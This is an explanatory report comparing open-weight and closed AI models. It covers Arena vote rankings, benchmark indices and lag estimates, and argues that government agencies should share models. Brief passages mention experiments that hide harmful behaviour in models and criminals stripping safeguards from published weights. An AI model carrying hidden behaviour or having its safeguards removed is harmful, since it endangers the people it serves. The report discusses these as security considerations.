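# The performance gap between open-weight and closed AI models, and the case for sharing AI code and models across government

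## Open-weight models, closed models and what a government can share

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer or its partners.

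In April 2025, Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reported that the best open-weight models had nearly matched the best closed ones within about a year. The difference on a popular public ranking fell from 8.04 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. Also in April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, required federal agencies to share the AI code and models they build. The memorandum's stated reason was that reuse saves taxpayers' money, so a separate argument is needed to show that the narrower gap is a reason for agencies to share.

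### Weights and code

A language model produces text one short piece, called a token, at a time. A program splits the input into tokens, turns each into numbers and puts those numbers through a long, fixed series of calculations, most of them multiplications and additions. The weights are the learned numbers used in these calculations. The calculations produce a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to make the correct next token more probable.

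Weights are useless without code to run them. In May 2026 the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a glossary that separates deployment code, which runs a finished model, from training code, which prepares the data and produces the weights. Someone who only wants to use a model needs just the weights and the deployment code. Most of the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, but copying the finished weights is no harder than copying any other very large file.

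### What a holder of the weights can do

Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. This may be the main attraction for a government office, since it never has to send tax returns or medical records to a company's servers. The office also has to find the computers and staff to run the model. When Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to use, the most common answer was the cost of infrastructure, at 27 percent (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

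The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages as uses. Because the model's weights already encode a great deal about language, fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than training from scratch. It produces a new set of weights, which the holder can copy and share if the licence allows.

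Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer trains an adapted model and gives the customer access to it. But the developer keeps the adapted weights, so the customer cannot move them to another supplier or share them with another department.

A downloaded model stays the same, but developers of closed models change them, sometimes without notice, and eventually retire them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems this causes for researchers who need to repeat an experiment. On one test, which asked whether a number was prime, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions, and both of those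 versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available. Such a shift would matter to an office that had built a procedure around the old behaviour, whether the models had become worse at arithmetic or had only changed how they tended to answer. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let users fix an exact version and guaranteed lasting access to it.

Access to a closed model can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. During such an interruption, customers have no copy of the model to run themselves. A government could make it illegal to use weights that people have already downloaded, but it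 could not disable those copies.

Most federal use of closed models works like an ordinary subscription. In September 2026, OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, to supply ChatGPT through 2028 at a price based on usage (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Agencies can use the service for that period, but OpenAI keeps the weights.

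Permanence also makes flaws harder to fix. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone who builds on the old version inherits the flaw.

### Why open weights are not the same as open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", a term from ordinary software, where it means that anyone may read, use, change and pass on the code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, also publishes a stricter Open Source AI Definition. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The data themselves can stay private, but the developer must disclose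 where they came from, how it selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get any that are available.

Hardly any well-known model meets this standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe. (This requirement comes from the newer definition for AI. The ten points listed beside the count on Mozilla's page come from the older definition for software and don't cover training data.) The analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models, 28 of them closed, and its *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* reports that none of the other 40 qualified as open source.

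Both samples consist of prominent models, and fully open models exist outside them. RedMonk left out OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, because it did not consider them particularly competitive. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. The two counts are therefore fairly clear evidence, but only about the models that compete for the top of the rankings.

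The G7's ministers responded to the muddle by proposing four labels.

| Label | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Public | Public | Public in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Public | Public | Public, or a detailed description where release is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Public | Not required | Not required | Open source |
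| Weights Available AI | Public | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

RedMonk's 40 models were split evenly between the bottom two rows. People usually use "open-weight" for both rows, and Mozilla also counts a model as open if its weights can be downloaded.

The distinction between those two rows matters to anyone who wants to pass a model on. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorted the licences by what they permit. DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, an open-weight release from OpenAI, whose models are mostly closed, have standard licences that let anyone modify and redistribute them. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires modified versions to have "Llama" in their names and forbids certain uses. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. That threshold is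 unlikely to affect a government office, but a restriction on use might, and courts have tested few of these terms.

An agency can run, adapt and copy a model that is only open-weight almost as freely as a fully open one, but it can't check what went into the model. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that, with open weights generally, the original developer's decisions about data and design become the default for everyone downstream, who may be unable to audit them fully or correct them.

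### Three acts that go by the name of sharing

Suppose a benefits agency receives thousands of letters a week, and clerks sort them by hand into appeals, changes of address, medical evidence and so on. The agency downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old letters that the clerks have already sorted. It now has adapted weights and some code that feeds scanned letters to the model and files the results.

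So far the agency has only used an open-weight model that someone else made. It has shared nothing of its own, and could continue this way for years. Its concerns at this stage are who trained the model, what flaws it might contain and what the licence says.

Next, a pensions agency with a similar pile of letters asks for the sorter, and the benefits agency gives it the weights and code. This is government-wide sharing. The pensions agency avoids the labelling and most of the training, and it can fine-tune the sorter again on its own letters. The benefits agency knows who has a copy, so if it discovers that the sorter misclassifies appeals as complaints, it can tell the pensions agency and supply a better version.

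Releasing the sorter on a public website would let anyone download it, including a company that wants to sell it, a student or a foreign intelligence service. Hosting sites can take a model down later, but nobody can recall the copies already made. The old letters used to train the sorter also contained names, illnesses and bank details, and a model can retain pieces of its training data. A leak of those details between two agencies under the same privacy law would already be bad, but a leak through publicly released weights would be permanent.

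The three acts are independent. An agency can share a model that it trained from scratch, and it can publish the code of its letter sorter while keeping the weights inside government. M-25-21 has separate provisions for sharing among agencies and for publishing code to the world. In public debate, people often confuse the acts. For example, they object to one agency giving another a letter sorter because criminals strip the safeguards from published weights. That warning may be sound, but it concerns public release. Worries about relying on Chinese models are about use, and they arise whether or not the agency shares its work.

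### How the first claim might support the second

If the benefits agency had built its sorter on a closed model, it could still share the written instructions it gives the model, the code that connects the model to the filing system, and its results on a test set of letters. These would be useful, but the agency could not share the model's weights, because it would only be renting the model. The pensions agency would need its own contract with the same developer. If the developer had fine-tuned the model for the benefits agency, the pensions agency might well have to pay for that work again, and it would depend on the developer to keep the fine-tuned version available.

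The performance of open-weight models affects how much an agency can share. An agency with a demanding task will rent a closed model if open-weight models are far behind, and will then have only the surrounding code to share. If the gap is small, it can build on an open-weight model without losing much quality and share the whole working system. Near-parity would therefore give agencies more to share, though it would not prove that sharing is worth the effort.

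How much the performance gap affects the case for sharing models depends on the task. Sorting letters is easy enough that an open-weight model well behind the best closed one might do it well, so the case for sharing a model for such work hardly depends on the size of the gap. For harder tasks the gap matters a good deal, and so does how it changes over time, because a shared model stays the same while closed models continue to improve. A comparison made in February 2025 is therefore a weak guide to what an agency should build on in 2026.

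Researchers have measured the gap in several ways. Some use the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers to the same question. Others combine scores from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Others write new tasks and keep them unpublished so that no developer can have trained a model on them. Researchers report the result either as a score gap, which is the difference between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day, or as a lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level that a closed model has already reached. When progress is slow, even a small score gap can mean a lag of many months.

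The evidence on sharing is more varied. It includes the federal rules, the record of what agencies have released under them, and arguments about cost that rest partly on experience with ordinary software. The evidence on security includes laboratory experiments, in which researchers try to extract private training data from a model or hide harmful behaviour in one, and documented cases of people misusing published weights. Figures on downloads and paid use help in assessing competition and how far agencies and companies would come to depend on a few foreign developers.

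## What users' votes show: a gap that fell from 8 percent to 1.7 percent and then grew

The figures of 8.04 and 1.70 percent come from Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types in a question or request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. By 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026), its general text leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9.2 million votes.

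### How votes become scores

Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry method, a statistical technique also used in sports rankings and online games. Each model gets a single score, and a program adjusts all the scores together to make the votes people cast as probable as possible. Ranking models by their share of votes won would be simpler, but it would place a model too high if it happened to meet weak opponents.

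Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If one model scores d points more than another, its expected win rate in votes between the two is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

Suppose model A wins 64 percent of its votes against model B, and B wins 64 percent against model C. A is then rated 100 points above B and 200 above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 76 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This is how Arena can rank hundreds of models without testing every pair. But the prediction depends on some assumptions set out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The votes have to be a fair sample of how each model performs, some chain of comparisons has to link every model to every other, and preferences have to be consistent, so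 that a model that beats B generally beats the models that B beats.

### The fall to 1.70 percent

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, the full version of the report that announced the narrowing, gives the scores for February 2025. The top closed model, one of Google's Gemini models, had 1,385 points, and the top open-weight model, from DeepSeek, had 1,362. By the formula, a 23-point lead means that about 53 percent of people who compared the two and had a preference would pick Google's answer.

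The report doesn't give the scores for January 2024, but the lead in points can be estimated from the percentage. A lead of 8.04 percent over a model with 1,100 to 1,200 points is 88 to 96 points, or a win rate of about 63 percent. The following year's edition lists the leaders of early 2024 as a version of GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. That version of GPT-4 has 25 January in its name, so an earlier one probably led at the start of the month.

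Over thirteen months, the closed leader's expected win rate fell from about 63 percent to 53 percent. That is a real narrowing, but users already preferred the open-weight model's answer more than a third of the time at the start, so "lagged significantly" may overstate the initial gap.

Stanford HAI found the same trend on tests with fixed answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, closed models' lead shrank from 15.9 percentage points in late 2023 to 0.1 at the end of 2024. This is weaker support than it looks because the best models were by then scoring around 90 percent, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

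### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

Arena scores, like temperatures in Celsius, have an arbitrary zero point, so the percentage gap between two scores is arbitrary too. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model, or subtract 1,000, without changing any predicted vote. In March 2026 the closed leader had 1,503 points and the open-weight leader 1,454, a gap of 49 points or 3.4 percent. Subtracting 1,000 from both scores would make the gap 10.8 percent, and adding 1,000 would make it 2.0 percent. The closed leader's expected win rate would be 57 percent in all three cases.

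The percentage gap also shrinks as models' scores rise, even if the gap in points and the win rate stay the same. In May 2023, when the best open-weight model had about 1,145 points, a gap of 49 points would have been 4.3 percent. By 2026 the same gap was 3.4 percent.

Points and win rates avoid both problems. The table converts Stanford's figures.

| Date | Top closed model | Top open-weight model | Gap in points | Gap as published | Win rate of closed model | Source of scores |
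|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 15.2% | 73% | Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | Probably Mixtral 8x7B | 88 to 96 | 8.04% | About 63% | 2025 edition |
| August 2024 | Not named | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 0.5% | 51% | 2026 edition |
| February 2025 | A Gemini model | DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% | 2025 edition |
| February 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% | 2026 edition |
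| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% | 2026 edition |

### How the two editions fit together

February 2025 appears twice in the table because the two editions used different scores. The 2026 edition took Arena's scores with "style control" switched on. This is a statistical adjustment that estimates how much a model gains from the style of its answers, such as their length and formatting, and removes that part. The 2025 edition mentions no adjustment for its main comparison, and its numbers look like the unadjusted ones. With the adjustment, the closed leader in February 2025 was OpenAI's o1 instead of a Gemini model, and its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points instead of 23. (The 2026 edition presents this as a gap between the US and China, but o1 was closed and R1 was open-weight, so the gap between closed and open-weight models can't have been larger.)

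The headline gaps of 8.04, 0.5, 1.70 and 3.3 percent come from two different sets of scores, so they should not be read as one series. The adjusted scores alone give a clearer history, with a gap of 174 points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024, at most 5 in February 2025 and 49 in March 2026. By these scores, open and closed models were practically level in early 2025, closer than the 1.70 percent figure implied. The gap then grew more than the change from 1.70 to 3.3 percent suggests, but it was still far below its 2023 level. Stanford HAI associates the reversal with new closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though that association doesn't settle what caused it.

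The 2026 edition also has two small inconsistencies. It gives the March 2026 gap as 3.4 percent in the text and 3.3 percent in the summary. Both are right if the first divides the 49 points by the open-weight model's score and the second by the closed model's. According to the summary, six of the models in Arena's top ten were closed, which would leave four open-weight ones. But the edition's chart of the top fifteen contains only closed models, from Anthropic, Google, xAI, OpenAI and the Chinese company ByteDance. The summary's count is probably a mistake, because the chart is consistent with the scores. The fifteen models were within about 46 points of each other, and GLM-5, the best open-weight model, was 49 points below the leader.

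The gap was much the same in late November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and closed models from Google, Anthropic and Meta held the first fifteen places, down to 1,493. (Meta's recent Muse models are closed, unlike its Llama models.) MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi's largely open-weight MiMo family, had 1,481. An open-weight model could have ranked between 1,481 and 1,493, so the gap was 34 to 46 points, which gives Gemini a win rate of 55 to 57 percent. That gap may be slightly smaller than in March, but Arena changed how it collects votes in May, so a difference of a few points means little.

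### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued that Arena's own rules were distorting the ranking. Most of them worked at Cohere, a company whose open-weight models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They examined 2 million votes and 243 models. Their main objection was to private testing, which let a developer enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta between January and March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

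A developer who picks the highest of twenty scores can end up with an inflated one even when the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on who voted and what they asked. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart.

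Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who chooses the best of many results is exploiting noise. Arena's better argument is that the luck doesn't last, because new votes after a model's release pull a lucky score back towards its true value. Arena calculates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain then shrinks towards zero. Arena has the stronger case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues had estimated much larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives both about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20, which can't both hold in the same simulation. Arena pointed out that the size of the effect depended on how much variation they had assumed.

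New votes don't remove a real difference between versions, though. If a developer tries many versions and keeps the one Arena's visitors like best, that version's score will stay high. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well the tastes of Arena's visitors match other users' needs, and on whether the developer releases the version it tested. Singh and colleagues warned that nothing guaranteed this. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, which Meta disputed. In November 2026 the public version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th, below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released nine months before Maverick.

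Private testing probably affects the gap between open-weight and closed models less than the argument about it would suggest. Meta, the heaviest tester, was at the time the best-known publisher of open weights, so open-weight models benefited too, though nearly all of Google's tests involved its closed Gemini models. If the closed leader alone had gained the full 11 points, the March 2026 gap would fall from 49 points to 38, and the win rate from 57 percent to 55. The February 2025 gap would fall by nearly half, from 23 points to 12, so that figure should be treated with more caution.

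### The dispute over data

Arena also sends developers the prompts that visitors give their models, and these prompts are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that closed models had received 61.4 percent of this data. Google and OpenAI alone had received 39.6 percent, slightly more than all the open-weight and fully open-source models together. This was partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of comparisons, against 3.3 percent for a model from the small company Reka.

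Arena objected that open models had 40.9 percent of the votes, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the paper. The lower number covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones such as Llama. The critics' estimate for both groups together is 38.6 percent, so the two sides hardly disagree about the total, only about whether that share is fair. Arena said it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer it.

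How much the extra data helps is less certain. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The model won 23.5 percent of its comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9 percent with 70 percent Arena data. Arena answered that an AI model, not people, judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect on Arena's own scores. That is a fair objection, though ArenaHard's rankings closely follow Arena's. The model also gained little on other tasks, which may be more worrying because it suggests that a developer can learn to please Arena's visitors without making a model much better at anything else.

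Arena has since changed some of its methods, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it began to give less weight to votes on models that appear very often. In September 2025 it began to mark a model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. These changes address the luck and some of the imbalance, but they don't stop a developer from testing many versions and publishing only one. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to prevent this by making every score public and permanent.

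### What a vote can measure

Even a perfectly run vote measures what people prefer, and people often prefer answers for reasons other than accuracy. A visitor can easily tell which of two emails sounds friendlier or which explanation is clearer. Checking a legal argument or a page of statistics takes much longer, and many visitors wouldn't know how. Style control removes some of the advantage of polished presentation, but it can't detect whether a confident answer is wrong. Votes also have cruder biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and it had to correct for a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

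The mix of prompts matters at least as much. When Arena created a separate leaderboard for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5 percent of prompts qualified. Any leading model can presumably handle most of the rest well. When two models both give a good answer, people vote by taste and the result is close to 50-50, even if one model is much better at difficult tasks. A small gap on the general leaderboard is therefore good evidence that open-weight models are nearly as pleasant to use for everyday chat, but not that they are close on hard problems or on jobs that take hours and many steps.

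The November 2026 standings contain a hint of this. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February, had 1,503 points, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, although GPT-6 Astra had joined in September. Anthropic's models had probably improved over those nine months, but most visitors' prompts were no longer hard enough to show it.

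Arena's other leaderboards can give quite different results. In July 2026, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the open-weight Kimi K3 overtook both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website. For a time, it led these two on that task, though they were among the strongest closed models and closed models led for general chat. Front-end coding suits a vote well because visitors can judge the result by looking at it and clicking around.

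In government, the general score is most relevant to tools like a writing assistant, where staff preferences are a reasonable test. It is much less relevant to the benefits agency's letter sorter. The agency needs to know how often a model mistakes an appeal for a complaint, and it would learn more from testing the model on a few hundred letters its clerks have already sorted than from Arena's 9 million votes.

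## What combined benchmark scores show: a lag of a few months

Benchmarks measure whether a model's answers are right, for example whether a calculation is correct or a program passes its tests, while Arena's votes show which answers people like. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, so researchers have to combine many of them to track the gap between open-weight and closed models over several years.

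A benchmark can only distinguish between models that get some of its questions right and some wrong, and the best models often pass through that range within months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was considerably better. Two much later models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Developers also choose different benchmarks, so two models from different years may have no test in common.

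Averaging each model's scores can mislead, because a weak model tested on easy benchmarks could score higher than a strong one tested on hard benchmarks. Schools have the same problem when students take different exams. AI researchers have adopted item response theory, a method from educational testing that addresses this problem.

### How many scores become one number

Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty. In the simplest version, which *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies to language models, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty b is

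1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and three units raise it to 95. This is the same S-shaped (logistic) curve that Arena uses, with a task in place of the opposing model.

As with Arena, a program estimates all the numbers together, this time from right and wrong answers rather than votes. A task that even strong models fail gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The program can again use other models to compare two that have no test in common.

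The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho and Denain work. It treats each whole benchmark as one item and adds a slope, α, for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model with capability C should then score, on a benchmark with difficulty D,

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

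| Model's score on the index | Expected result on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected result on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To raise its score from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating two models in that range, but worse at separating two that are both far above it.

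The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have scores on only some of them. The original paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch set the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so expressing a gap between models as a percentage would be as misleading here as on Arena.

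The index's biggest simplification is reducing a model's abilities to a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture them, and they found some clear misfits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Two models with the same index score can therefore differ considerably on a particular task.

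### The score gap and the lag

On a chart of index scores over time, one stepped line shows the best closed model available on each date, and a second, usually lower, shows the best open-weight model. The score gap on any date is the vertical distance between the lines. The lag is the horizontal distance from the open-weight line back to the point where the closed line first reached the same score.

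The lag in time and the gap in points can move quite differently. Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it 151.6 points. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 points, had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so Kimi's lag was at least five months. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7 points, 6.1 more than Kimi. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4 points. Kimi's gap to OpenAI's best model grew to 7.8 points, while its lag grew by only three days.

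Dividing the score gap by the rate at which closed models improve gives a rough estimate of the lag. It is only rough because closed models improve in jumps rather than at a steady rate, but it is useful for checking whether a published gap and a published lag are consistent.

### Epoch's estimates: three months, then four

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (rounded to three in its headline), with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was almost no gap. Llama 3.1 405B was about level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

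For the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch described the lag as slightly longer than before, but the two estimates don't show that it grew, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method changed. The first estimate averaged the lag over performance levels, and the second averaged it over days.

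The estimated lag varies more with the definition of catching up than from one period to the next. Index scores contain noise, so Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and more so when the data are noisier. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

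The stricter figure, six months, seems to fit the score gap better. OpenAI's best score rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months to gain. The four-month figure is therefore best read as the time until an open-weight model can no longer be clearly told apart from an older closed one, and the six-month figure as the time until it beats that model.

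Epoch also recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so existing scores can change. OpenAI's o3 had about 144 points in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, though nobody had retrained it. A shift of 3 points is large compared with an average gap of 8.

By 1 September 2026 the gap on Epoch's index had fallen to 5 points, according to Mozilla. That figure is for a single day, so it may reflect recent releases more than a trend. Epoch has found longer lags in particular fields. Its research page, *Open-weight models*, lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and, in September, about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

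### How the lag changes from day to day

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on 3 December 2026 with a different index, the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response estimate across the company's own evaluations. For each open-weight model, Raschka took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

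The best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. When its weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

The lag grows after each open-weight release until the next one. Suppose a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on arrival. The lag would climb from 64 days to 154, then drop back to 64 with the next release, averaging 109 days. A measurement could therefore give anything from about two months on release day to about five months just before the next release, even though the pattern had not changed. An average over many days, like Epoch's, is a better summary than a lag measured at release, when the gap is smallest.

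Raschka also gives the lag at release for some earlier models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These lags show no steady trend.

The model's country of origin affected the lag more than the choice of day did. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December with a score of 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Two days later the lag was 177 days. An agency that ruled out Chinese models would therefore have faced a lag of nearly six months instead of three, even though Ergo had come out that week.

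An agency's lag also grows while it prepares a model for use. If the benefits agency had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro the day it was released and then spent six months adapting and checking it, the letter sorter would have gone into use about eight months behind the best closed models. Some of that delay would occur with a closed model too, since the agency would also have to check it.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

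Raschka's date happens to match an earlier forecast. On 22 June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, was half joking, and also showed why the line might be wrong.

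The same calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis gave a quite different picture. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Coding had improved most, from 15 months behind to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately. (The 18 aren't independent. Four of them are indices that combine other tests, including the Intelligence Index itself, so the average counts some results more than once.)

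On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 31 points. The flat average of nearly five months overestimated the lag by almost two months, and the trend line underestimated it by three. The test is imperfect because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin used the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores rather than an item response estimate. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also shows that the company replaced many of the Intelligence Index's component tests between June and November. Still, only a very large difference between the two indices could turn a three-month lag into none.

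The line looked steep partly because the Intelligence Index is built around today's hard tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a tracker that applies the index to all earlier models, warns that the order of the weakest ones is unreliable as a result. It put DeepSeek-V3 at 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, the widest gap on its chart. By June 2026 the lag at release was down to 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2. On Epoch's index, however, DeepSeek-V3's lag was only about three and a half months, because it scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until September 2024.

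A forum post from June 2026, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, redrew this kind of chart with Epoch's scores and did not find the same sharp drop in the lag. The chart left out GLM-5.2, the newest open-weight leader, because Epoch had not yet scored it. Even so, the choice of index clearly affects whether the lag shows a trend to extrapolate.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject the single line. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they argue that each generation of models needs its own benchmarks, and that the gap opens and closes with each one. They ran most of the tests themselves. By their figures, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current generation of agents. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each generation.

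That pattern comes from three generations of models and depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 came out soon after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time would have fallen by less than a third. The 4.8-month figure for Opus 4.5 is more useful as a check on Epoch's results. Kimi K2.6, the model that passed Opus 4.5, had a lag of at least five months by plain scores on Epoch's index.

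### An estimate from the length of tasks

Mozilla reached a similar figure from another kind of measurement. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind.

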